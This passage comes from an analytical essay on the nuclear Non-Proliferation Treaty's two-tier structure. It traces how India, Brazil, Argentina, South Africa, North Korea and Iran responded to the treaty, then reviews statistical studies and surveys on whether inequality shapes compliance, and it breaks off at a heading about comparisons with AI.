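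India saw the treaty's unequal terms as a security problem as well as an unfairness, because they favored a nuclear-armed enemy. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. The treaty would let China keep its weapons without inspection, while India would have to accept inspectors and give up the option of building its own. In April 1967, Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, told the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that the treaty's discriminatory inspection "compounds the asymmetry of the power balance", according to the Indian magazine Frontline.

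### The tests of 1974 and 1998

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It called the test a peaceful explosion, relying on the distinction that Husain had privately dismissed six years earlier. The test did not breach the NPT because India had not joined it.

Several motives could explain why India tested in 1974. Its scientists wanted to prove what they could do. The United States had sent an aircraft carrier towards India during India's 1971 war with Pakistan, and had since grown friendlier with China. Gandhi faced high inflation and a national rail strike, and the test made her more popular. She consulted very few people and they left few records, so historians cannot rank these motives with much confidence. The treaty's inequality does little to explain the timing, since it was the same in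 1974 as in 1968.

India then waited 24 years before testing again, on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan followed with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended India's decision in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). Kumar notes that Indian diplomats had used the phrase "atomic apartheid" since the 1960s to attack the superpowers' offer to sell nuclear explosion services while denying others the technology. Singh applied the idea to security, writing that most of the northern hemisphere had its own nuclear weapons or an ally's protection, while Africa and southern Asia had neither.

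Singh said that three developments had left India no choice. In his view, the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 had made five arsenals permanently legitimate. In 1996 other governments wrote the test-ban treaty so that it could not enter into force without India, which put pressure on India to give up testing. China was also helping Pakistan's nuclear programme, and the United States was unwilling or unable to stop that help. He argued that India could have accepted an untested nuclear option only in a world that had not legitimised nuclear weapons.

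Only the first of these is mainly a complaint about inequality. Vajpayee's letter to President Bill Clinton on the day of the first tests, which the *New York Times* published, gave China and its help to Pakistan as the reason. Singh's argument about the treaties fits the timing of the tests better than any similar argument does for 1974, because an earlier Indian government had prepared a test in late 1995 and put it off after American satellites saw the work. But the treaties may have mattered more because they set a deadline than because India resented them. If India expected a test ban to close off its option, it had a reason to test soon, whether or not the ban was fair.

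Domestic politics also helps to explain when India tested. Vajpayee's party, the BJP, had wanted a nuclear-armed India for decades, and its government tested within two months of taking office. Singh denied an electoral motive, saying that one simple device would have satisfied voters. This defence is weak because scientists and generals might want an elaborate series of tests whatever the politicians wanted. An Indian critic wrote in Himal Southasian that opposition to "nuclear apartheid" was not the real reason for the tests, and that India was safer than it had been ten years earlier, partly because relations with China had improved.

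The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* puts less weight on the BJP. It describes a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and a strong public desire for international recognition. It suggests that another government might well have tested nuclear weapons eventually. Singh's article supports the point about recognition. After thirty years of attacking a hierarchy of states, India now wanted a place at the top, and Singh declared it a nuclear-weapon state, a status he said was not for others to grant.

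### The 2008 exemption

The United States sanctioned India in 1998 and sent Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott to negotiate with Singh. Talbott did not achieve his main non-proliferation aims, according to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024), but the talks improved relations enough that Clinton visited New Delhi in March 2000. The civil nuclear agreement that George W. Bush offered in 2005 went much further.

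To carry out the nuclear deal with India, Bush needed the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's 1974 test and sets common rules for its members' nuclear exports. Since 1992 its guidelines had required non-nuclear buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which India could not do while it was making weapons. On 6 September 2008 the group waived this condition for India alone. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for tighter terms but gave way under American pressure.

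India promised in return to separate its civil and military plants, put the civil ones under safeguards, continue its moratorium on testing and tighten its export controls. It placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. The other eight and the plants that make weapons material remained outside safeguards.

The waiver did not breach the NPT's trade rule, since safeguards would cover the supplies. But in 1995 the parties had agreed on principles under which new supply arrangements should require safeguards on all of the recipient's nuclear activities and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India met neither condition, yet it obtained the main civil benefit of treaty membership and kept its arsenal.

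Bush's supporters argued that India would never disarm, that it had kept its technology from spreading to others, and that inspecting some reactors was better than inspecting almost none. Critics answered that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons, and they feared for the treaty's credibility. No party left the NPT over the waiver. India had by then spent 34 years largely cut off from nuclear trade, and a state considering the same path would have to expect a similar wait, with no assurance that a major power would want closer ties with it at the end.

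### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina objected to the treaty in much the same language as India. According to declassified American documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), Brazil saw the treaty as an "affront to Brazilian sovereignty". Argentina's ambassador to the UN, José María Ruda, called it the disarmament of the disarmed. Both abstained with India in June 1968.

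Argentina and Brazil then built uranium enrichment plants in secret, outside safeguards and mostly under military rule. Argentina announced its plant in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Historians have found no order from either government to build a bomb, though the Brazilian air force dug a deep shaft suitable for a nuclear test. The two countries were rivals, but neither had a nuclear-armed neighbour.

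Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve in 1979, when they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river. Elected presidents replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil then invited each other to see their countries' secret nuclear plants. In 1991 their successors created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Another agreement let the IAEA inspect all nuclear material in both countries.

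Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities on the same terms through ABACC, their joint safeguards agency. By 1994 both governments had accepted nearly every duty of a non-nuclear-weapon state without joining the NPT. Argentina joined in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998, although the treaty still favoured the same five states.

Brazil joined the treaty after its indefinite extension, which Singh said had left India no choice, and four months after India's tests. If the extension alone had been intolerable, Brazil should have resisted it too. Brazil had no enemy comparable to China, and its civilian leaders wanted foreign technology and investment that suppliers were reluctant to provide to a country outside the treaty. Democracy, better relations with Argentina and economic need all encouraged Brazil to join during these years, so their separate effects are hard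 to measure.

Brazil still objected to the treaty's two-tier structure when it joined. Its Congress approved the treaty on the understanding that Article VI required effective steps towards eliminating nuclear weapons. Neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted the IAEA's additional protocol. Both now resist new duties as members of the treaty, which is a much smaller problem for other states than their uninspected enrichment programmes were.

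### South Africa

South Africa's white-minority government stayed out of the NPT for more than twenty years, but it was poorly placed to complain that the treaty discriminated between states. It said publicly that inspectors might expose commercial secrets in its uranium industry. Secretly, it built nuclear weapons, six of them according to a history of non-proliferation in the magazine Asterisk. It feared the Cuban troops and Soviet weapons in Angola, and apartheid had left it with few reliable allies. It planned to reveal or test a bomb in a crisis to compel Western governments to help.

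An agreement in December 1988 provided for Cuba to withdraw from Angola and for neighbouring Namibia to become independent. F. W. de Klerk became president the following year and soon ordered the dismantling of the weapons. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, after finishing the work, because the 1967 cut-off meant that it had to disarm first. De Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, and IAEA inspectors examined the old production records to check that no weapons material was missing.

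De Klerk said that the threat had gone and that the weapons hindered South Africa's return to normal diplomacy. Some historians suspect that he also wanted to keep a bomb from the African National Congress, which was likely to win the first election open to all races. Officials destroyed most of the programme's papers, so the evidence is mostly what leaders said later. On either account, the five nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm did not stop South Africa from giving up its weapons.

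The next government drew on this history in its diplomacy. At the 1995 conference, South African diplomats proposed much of the package of principles that made indefinite extension acceptable to other non-aligned states. South Africa later joined the prohibition treaty. It gained influence in nuclear diplomacy partly by having no nuclear weapons, although many politicians assume a state needs them for status.

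### How North Korea left

American officials saw the weakness in the withdrawal clause before the treaty was signed. According to National Security Archive documents, they warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons.

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, at Soviet urging, but took more than six years to bring a safeguards agreement into force. IAEA inspectors then found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 they asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, citing the IAEA's alleged lack of impartiality and American military exercises with South Korea. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, when the United States agreed to talks. In 1994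 it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors.

That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the fuel oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. The other parties to the treaty have never agreed on whether it could do this, and successive conference presidents have avoided asking them to decide.

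North Korea faced no immediate penalty for withdrawing. The Security Council took no action against it until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then its first nuclear device. The sanctions became severe only after further tests, when it already had nuclear weapons. In 2016 and 2017 the Council banned most of North Korea's exports and limited its oil imports, and its recorded exports fell by roughly nine-tenths between 2016 and 2018.

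North Korea left the treaty citing American hostility, not in protest at the broken promise of disarmament. Inspectors had caught it in a probable violation before it first gave notice. It withdrew under the treaty's rules, but it had developed its nuclear programme partly by breaking them.

### Iran's claim to enrichment

Iran signed the NPT on the day it opened for signature in 1968 and ratified it in 1970. Its main legal claim rests on Article IV, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said in Mehr News' *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats* that exercising this right is one reason for Iran's membership.

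Article IV does not mention enrichment. Iran reads it as covering the whole fuel cycle, while American governments have generally denied that it includes any specific right to enrich. Iran has a strong case that the treaty does not forbid enrichment under safeguards, which Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all carry out. But Article IV protects only peaceful uses, and Iran had hidden parts of its programme for eighteen years when an opposition group exposed the Natanz plant in 2002. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in 2005. The Security Council then ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and such orders bind UN members regardless of what Article IV allows.

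The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003. Iran had revived its nuclear ambitions in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq attacked it with chemical weapons and other governments did little to help. Fear of attack explains the secrecy of this work better than anger over Article VI does, although Iran denies ever having sought a weapon.

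A 2015 agreement with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany allowed Iran to enrich uranium up to 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and reached 60% in 2021; weapons normally use about 90%. Inspectors can no longer verify Iran's 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

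### The attacks and the debate on leaving

The Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The reason was Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later IAEA report. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three of them on 22 June.

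Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. The agency replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled them in November. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A bill to leave the NPT reached parliament's officials on 28 March, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill also proposed a new pact with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology.

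In September 2026 the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 in favour, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* from Al-Ahed News, a Hezbollah outlet. Inspectors had still seen none of Iran's main nuclear sites apart from the Bushehr power plant, which they visited that month. In a report of 13 November, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly adds that this is a failure of verification and does not prove that Iran has diverted anything. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while the American military threat remained, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran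 hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the government to consider leaving the treaty. Its statement called this and a revision of defence doctrine an "inevitable necessity", according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). But TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* reports that Baghaei said on 23 November nobody had notified the foreign ministry of a decision to withdraw. The same day, the head of parliament's security committee said members would pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026).

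Iranians who want to leave the treaty mostly cite the attacks. "The NPT has brought us no benefit," said Ebrahim Rezaei, the committee's spokesman, in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. He complained that the treaty had neither protected Iran from nuclear powers nor prevented repeated strikes on its plants. Some members of parliament also say Iran never received the civil technology the treaty promised, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*. Russia, however, completed the Bushehr reactor and supplies its fuel.

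A few in Iran object to the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The hardline Paydari Front criticized the two-tier system in a statement of 24 October, and also argued that recent wars proved Iran's need for a nuclear deterrent. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026), written for the hawkish Middle East Forum, reports both arguments. Iran accepted the two tiers for more than fifty years, so the recent wars better explain why so many officials now discuss leaving.

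The threat to leave is also useful in negotiations. Global Times' *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on US behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the decision would depend on American behaviour, and listed Iran's terms for ending the war. The threat may be more useful than leaving, because formal notice would give Iran's enemies three months' warning, and one member of parliament cautioned that leaving might suggest that Iran was moving towards a bomb. North Korea took that risk while American forces were occupied elsewhere and much of Seoul was within range of its artillery, whereas Iran would be taking it after two rounds of air attacks.

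### Selective enforcement

Iranian officials have a better case when they compare their treatment with that of India and Israel.

| | India | Israel | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | None | None | Article II, since 1970 |
| Inspection duty | Plants that India lists | Particular items only | All nuclear material |
| Warheads in January 2026 (SIPRI) | 190 | 90 | None known |
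| Findings of breach of safeguards duties | None | None | 2005 and 2025 |
| Treatment by major powers | Sanctions after its tests, then the 2008 trade exemption | American silence about its weapons since 1969 | UN sanctions, then Israeli and American attacks |

Baghaei complains that the United States and its allies interpret the treaty so that a member must answer to states that never joined it and have their own arsenals. امیرحسینی, in *نشست خبری هفتگی سخنگوی وزارت امور خارجه آغاز شد*, quotes him calling this approach political and discriminatory. He plainly meant Israel, which kept its own weapons sites closed to inspection and bombed plants that Iran had declared to the IAEA.

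The usual reply is that the legal obligations differ. India and Israel never promised to do without nuclear weapons, whereas Iran did, received the right to civil nuclear trade in return, and twice failed to meet its inspection duties. The reply is correct on the narrow question of who broke the treaty.

The argument that a state's duties depend on what it has signed justifies referring Iran to the Security Council better than it justifies bombing it. Neither the NPT nor the IAEA's rules authorise a member, let alone a state outside the treaty, to attack another member's plants, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. The argument also makes refusal look attractive, because it implies that India did better by staying out of the treaty and waiting. Supporters of the treaty can answer that most states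 want their neighbours' promises more than they want a bomb, but that will not persuade a state whose enemies already have one.

Comparing states with the same legal duties is a fairer test of bias. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally and a party to the NPT, admitted that its scientists had secretly separated plutonium and enriched a little uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, though it made one against Iran the following year. South Korea's scientists had produced less than a gram of each material, and its government disclosed the work and let inspectors follow it up, while Iran had built large facilities and misled inspectors for years. Those differences justify much of the gap in treatment, but they do not obviously justify finding only Iran in formal breach.

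The major powers' interests are easier to see in how they treated states outside the treaty. India and Pakistan had the same legal position in 2008, but only India received an exemption. Pakistan's chief enrichment scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which was a good reason to refuse Pakistan. But the United States also wanted India as a counterweight to China. In 1981, after Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was under safeguards, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called on Israel to put its nuclear plants under safeguards. Israel ignored the request, and the Council did nothing to enforce it.

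Iran's obligations still apply despite selective enforcement. But governments that tolerated Israel's weapons have a harder time claiming that they are only upholding a rule, and the inconsistency gives Russia and China an easy argument for voting against them.

### Grievance and cause

The treaty's inequality cannot by itself explain why these countries changed course, because it was nearly constant across all of them and over the decades. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa joined the treaty when their enemies became less threatening and they had more to gain from normal relations abroad. North Korea left during a confrontation with the United States, and Iran's debate over leaving grew sharply after it came under attack.

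The grievance can still affect how strongly a state reacts to other pressures. Sarabhai told McNamara that the treaty's unequal inspection made it "very difficult to sell" in India. Signing would have meant defending an arrangement that most Indians thought insulting, and leaders who wanted a bomb could present building one as a stand for equality. The grievance probably made refusal politically easier at home, even though officials had decided on other grounds. This effect is hard to prove, because a government will use a popular argument whether or not it believes it.

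India is the only one of the six cases where this history relies on confidential advice written while ministers were deciding. For the others, the evidence is mostly timing and what leaders chose to say. All six also attract historians because they had serious nuclear programmes. Dozens of other governments made the same complaint about the treaty but never came close to building a weapon, so a history of only these six will tend to make the complaint look more dangerous than it was.

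## Statistical studies and surveys on inequality and compliance

Statistical studies can include every state, not just the few with serious nuclear programmes. But governments hide their programmes, so researchers disagree about which states had one and when it began or ended. Because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, reclassifying a few cases can change a study's result.

Whether joining the NPT makes a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons is a separate question from whether the nuclear powers' failure to disarm makes other states less cooperative. The treaty could restrain its members very well and still lose much of their goodwill.

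### Does the treaty restrain its members?

NPT members have sought nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but this does not prove that the treaty restrained them. The comparison is subject to selection bias, because states that never wanted a bomb gave up little by joining and so were more likely to join.

Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons, the other 20 want them, and the treaty has no effect. If 75 of the uninterested states and 5 of the interested ones join, then 5 of the 80 members (about 6%) seek a bomb, compared with 15 of the 20 non-members (75%). The treaty looks very effective although it has changed nothing. A researcher could avoid this error by comparing only the interested states, all of which seek a bomb whether or not they have joined, but real governments do not reveal which group they belong to.

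The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get round this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They analysed country-years (one country in one year). As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, they estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT. They then paired country-years that were very similar in that estimate and in other characteristics, but where only one of the two countries had joined. Across these pairs, they compared how often members and non-members pursued nuclear weapons and how often they acquired them.

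Treaty membership was associated with significantly less of both. The estimated chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, which is 83% lower. Earlier research was much less clear. Of the 13 quantitative studies Fuhrmann and Lupu counted, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

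CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most advanced attempt so far to identify the treaty's effect, but matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that intention. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, which is reassuring but does not rule them out.

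Hidden differences between states could bias the estimate either way. It would overstate the treaty's effect if members mostly stayed non-nuclear because they had never wanted the bomb, and understate it if some governments joined while already planning to cheat, as Libya may have done when it ratified in 1975. Other states join sincerely and later come under leaders who want a bomb. Those leaders may find that they cannot expel the inspectors without revealing their plans. The treaty then restrains the government, but membership data alone would not show this.

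Every non-nuclear member accepted the same unequal terms, so comparing members with non-members measures the combined effect of inspections, civil benefits, neighbours' promises and inequality. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not isolate the effect of the two tiers. An equal treaty might have restrained these states better, or the nuclear powers might have refused to join it.

### Sanctions as another explanation

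American sanctions may account for some of the restraint that Fuhrmann and Lupu attribute to the treaty. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws cutting off aid to states that acquired certain sensitive nuclear technology. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that these laws made the threat of sanctions credible for the first time. He finds that sanctions have since failed to halt existing weapons programmes but have deterred other states from starting one.

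This argument also depends on a selection effect. Governments that would suffer badly from American sanctions will probably never begin a programme. Those that go ahead expect to withstand sanctions or doubt that the United States will impose them. The United States therefore imposes sanctions mostly on the states least likely to give in, such as India in 1998, and anyone who studies only those cases will conclude that sanctions do not work.

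Miller's later book on the subject largely persuaded its reviewers in a roundtable for ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists. Julia Macdonald thought significant evidence supported his claim that sanctions had limited proliferation since the mid-1970s. Jayita Sarkar praised him for basing his case on rational calculation while leaving room for domestic politics, bureaucracies and norms.

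The effects of sanctions and of the treaty are hard to separate. States that depended on American trade and protection had more to fear from sanctions, and Washington could press them harder to join the NPT. If matching did not fully capture that dependence, some of the treaty's apparent effect is due to sanctions. But sanctions also work better because of the treaty. Inspectors supply evidence of violations, and other countries are easier to recruit against a state that has broken a promise than against one that never made any.

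A state can comply with the treaty because it fears sanctions, even if it thinks the treaty is unfair. Fairness may matter more to the countries whose help the United States needs. Sanctions do little to a state that can buy what it wants elsewhere, so their success depends partly on whether other governments are willing to enforce them. Many of those governments have no nuclear weapons and have their own complaints about the NPT.

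### How failure to disarm might matter

People on both sides of the debate over whether disarmament helps to stop proliferation had long treated their answer as obvious. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, grouped their arguments under five headings. Each heading can include arguments for either side, as these examples show.

| Heading | Why a failure to disarm could matter | Why it might not |
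|---|---|---|
| Security | A state's main rival may be one of the five nuclear-weapon states | Most states worry more about their neighbours |
| Institutions and bargaining | States may refuse new duties until others keep old promises | They still gain from rules that bind their neighbours |
| Norms | Keeping an arsenal implies that nuclear weapons are legitimate | A state can reject the bomb for itself whatever others do |
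| Domestic politics | Politicians can win support by attacking an unequal treaty | Few voters follow nuclear diplomacy |
| Psychology | Leaders who feel cheated may refuse to help even at a cost | Officials may put interests before resentment |

*Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Jeffrey Knopf's International Security policy brief based on the article, also distinguishes direct from indirect links. In a direct link, the nuclear powers' conduct leads another state to seek a bomb. In an indirect one, disappointed states stop helping to enforce the rules, which makes it easier for some other state to get a bomb. The disappointed states may not want nuclear weapons themselves, so a study that looks only at who builds a bomb could easily miss their role.

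Knopf considers fairness the strongest reason to expect a link. Like Tannenwald, he cites states that object to taking on new duties while the nuclear powers' promises remain unkept. Research in psychology shows that people react strongly to unfair treatment. In one well-known experiment, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Many people turn down small offers, even though a small amount is better than nothing. In the same way, a government might refuse to strengthen the NPT although it would be worse off if more states had the bomb. But foreign ministries have more time to think about their interests than players in a laboratory do.

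Some critics expect disarmament to encourage proliferation instead, because American cuts would make allies doubt the protection they get and some would then want their own weapons. A research project led by Knopf on such security guarantees found that allies pay less attention to the number of American warheads than to their relationship with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and whether the United States consults them. On that evidence, the United States could make cuts without alarming its allies if it consulted them first.

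Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation, though the policy brief calls the likely effect modest. He reasons that neither side's arguments hold in every case, so some link probably exists and varies in strength. This reasoning makes a link plausible but does not show that it is large enough to notice. Scheinman (2021), by a former American non-proliferation envoy, finds the record largely inconclusive on whether disarmament slows proliferation, partly because there are so few cases.

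### Testing the link with the American arsenal

The best-known statistical test, Kroenig's *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016), found no link between the size of the US arsenal and other states' behavior on proliferation. It compared the arsenal's size in each year from 1945 to 2011 with other states' decisions to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, their supply of sensitive nuclear technology, and votes on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. Kroenig concluded that American nuclear posture explains little or nothing about what other states do once one allows for security, economic and political factors. In their 2014 introduction to a collection of studies, Gartzke and Kroenig had also found little systematic evidence that posture affects proliferation.

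These results count against the claim that each cut to the American nuclear arsenal makes other states less likely to seek a bomb. *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (2017), an article in a US Air Force journal, questions whether leaders consider that arsenal when they make such decisions. It argues that states have more reason to fear American conventional forces, and that Kroenig's analysis should have included where those forces are based. This objection is sensible, since Iran and North Korea have both complained about American military action or exercises.

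But the size of the American arsenal is a poor measure of how unfair the treaty seems. Every other state faces the same American total in a given year, so 67 years of data contain only 67 values for arsenal size, however many countries the study includes. Anything else that changed worldwide in those years, such as the end of the Cold War, could hide an effect or create a false one. The NPT was not in force for the first 25 of those years, so no state could resent a broken Article VI promise during that time. The legal inequality is also the same whether the United States has 30,000 warheads or 4,000.

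Non-nuclear governments say they judge disarmament by signs other than warhead numbers. According to the International Security brief, they care more about policies that show whether the nuclear powers intend to keep their weapons forever, and American ratification of the test-ban treaty would impress them more than another cut in warheads. George W. Bush's government roughly halved the usable American stockpile while abandoning the thirteen disarmament steps agreed in 2000. A study based on warhead numbers would count those years as great progress on disarmament, although many non-nuclear states thought the opposite.

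An average can also hide opposite reactions. If a cut made non-aligned states more cooperative and some American allies more anxious, the two effects could cancel out in data covering all states. Analysing allies and non-aligned states separately would test for this.

Security Council votes also provide little evidence about the governments most likely to feel cheated by the treaty, because the Council has only fifteen members at a time and the five nuclear-weapon states always hold a third of the seats.

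### Cooperation short of the bomb

Unfairness might make states uncooperative without driving them to build weapons. The IAEA's additional protocol, which allows wider inspections, is a good place to look for this effect because a state can refuse it without breaking the NPT. No state had a protocol in force when the IAEA approved the model text in May 1997. By 2024, about three-quarters of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had one, even though the nuclear powers had failed to carry out most of what they promised in 2000 and 2010.

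Disappointment over disarmament did not stop most governments from accepting stronger inspections. It may have delayed some of them, and it may explain part of the opposition among the rest. But some of the states without a protocol are small, with hardly any nuclear activity and few officials to handle the paperwork, so counting every missing protocol as a protest would exaggerate the resentment.

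Kaplow (2015) combines many such decisions into one estimate of how strongly a state favours non-proliferation. He uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to estimate pupils' ability from the questions they get right. Nearly every state has joined the NPT, so joining it reveals little, just as a correct answer to an easy question reveals little about a pupil. Accepting a more demanding agreement reveals more. Kaplow argues that other governments look at the same pattern of memberships when they decide whether to punish a violator.

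A researcher could use this measure to see whether support falls after the nuclear powers break a promise. But governments rarely leave agreements, so memberships change slowly and the measure could miss a lot of irritation. Speeches change faster, and *Is the NPT unraveling* (2020) applies text analysis to what governments say at review conferences. This is closer to measuring the grievance itself, although a government can complain in every speech and still cooperate.

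States also join treaties and cast votes for many reasons besides fairness. Fuhrmann and Li (2008), in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied why states ratify nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties, whose members all have the same duties, and found only limited support for the idea that norms or reputation influence the decision. When the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, nine of its 35 members voted neither for nor against. Some may have disliked selective enforcement, while others may have wanted good relations with Iran or thought the referral unwise, and we cannot tell these motives apart from the vote alone.

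### What the public thinks

Politicians can exploit resentment of an unequal treaty only if voters feel it or can be brought to feel it. In June 2023, pollsters surveyed 27,250 people online in 24 countries. A majority in every country supported the prohibition treaty, and support was similar in countries under American nuclear protection (about 75%) and other non-nuclear countries (77%).

Many people also wanted their own country to have the bomb. Approval of a national weapons programme was 85% in Egypt, 79% in Saudi Arabia and 69% in South Korea, but only 47% in Brazil, 41% in Mexico and 38% in South Africa. All six countries have the same status under the NPT, so that status cannot explain the differences. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and South Korea each have a nearby rival that has nuclear weapons or might acquire them. The other three have no such rival, although Mexico borders the nuclear-armed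 United States.

Someone could reasonably support both the treaty and a bomb. The pollsters described the treaty as seeking to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide, and a person could welcome that goal while wanting protection until it is reached. The answers show that many people dislike a world with nuclear weapons, but not whether the same people would object to inspections because five states are exempt from the NPT's ban.

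Experiments can test causes more directly, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. *Public Support for Nuclear Proliferation* (Spektor, Fasolin and Camargo, 2022) found that the external security environment was a major influence on whether Brazilians wanted their country to acquire nuclear weapons. It concluded that the public thinks strategically about the bomb, considering both enemies and allies. Security mattered this much even though Brazil has complained about the NPT's inequality for decades.

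In an experiment described in the Ikeda Center's *Nuclear Disarmament*, groups given different kinds of material on nuclear weapons showed no meaningful differences in attitudes on most questions. People who read historical and humanitarian material did rate abolition as more likely than the control group did, though this doesn't show that they wanted their government to work for it. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong on about one question in ten, so it is slight evidence.

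Vranka (2024) presented an experiment in which one group read arguments against nuclear deterrence, for example that India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999 although both had the bomb, and a control group read about international trade. The arguments made people less convinced that deterrence works and less positive about nuclear weapons, but did not significantly change which policies they supported. Governments may have more success when they argue against disarmament. In an experiment on 1,219 Americans, official criticism of the prohibition treaty shifted opinion about it, as did information about what others in the participants' social groups thought.

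Much of this research concerns Americans and their allies. *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), for example, covers NATO countries. Citizens of countries protected by nuclear weapons have less reason to resent the treaty's two tiers than Egyptians or Indonesians do, so weak reactions among them do not establish how people elsewhere would react.

### The missing comparison

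None of these results isolates the effect of two-tier status. Researchers could test it with a survey that describes the same treaty to everyone and changes only the duties of the nuclear powers. One group would read that every state must disarm by a fixed date, and a second that five states may keep their weapons. A third group would read that the five are keeping their weapons but cutting their arsenals, and a fourth that they are keeping their weapons and enlarging their arsenals. Everyone would then say whether their government should join, accept stricter inspections and help punish violators. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of unequal rules, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the disarmament record. Diplomats and legislators would be more useful subjects than the general public, though harder to recruit.

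An ideal test of how exemptions affect governments' actual behaviour would compare two treaties that differed only in whether some members were exempt. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons, and nearly every state has joined. But the great powers valued chemical weapons much less than nuclear ones, so they gave up less by accepting equal rules. Equal rules also did not guarantee compliance, since Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

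A more practical study would follow the same states before and after an event that made the NPT look less fair. A researcher could compare how quickly non-aligned states and American allies accepted the additional protocol before and after the Bush administration dropped the thirteen steps. Acceptance would slow in both groups anyway, because the keenest states sign first, but it should slow more among the non-aligned states if unfairness mattered. The 2003 American invasion of Iraq complicates this test because it angered many of the same governments. The 2008 trade exemption for India may be a better event to study, because it gave a state outside the treaty one of the main benefits of membership and did little to change most members' security.

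## Scholarly comparisons of nuclear technology and AI

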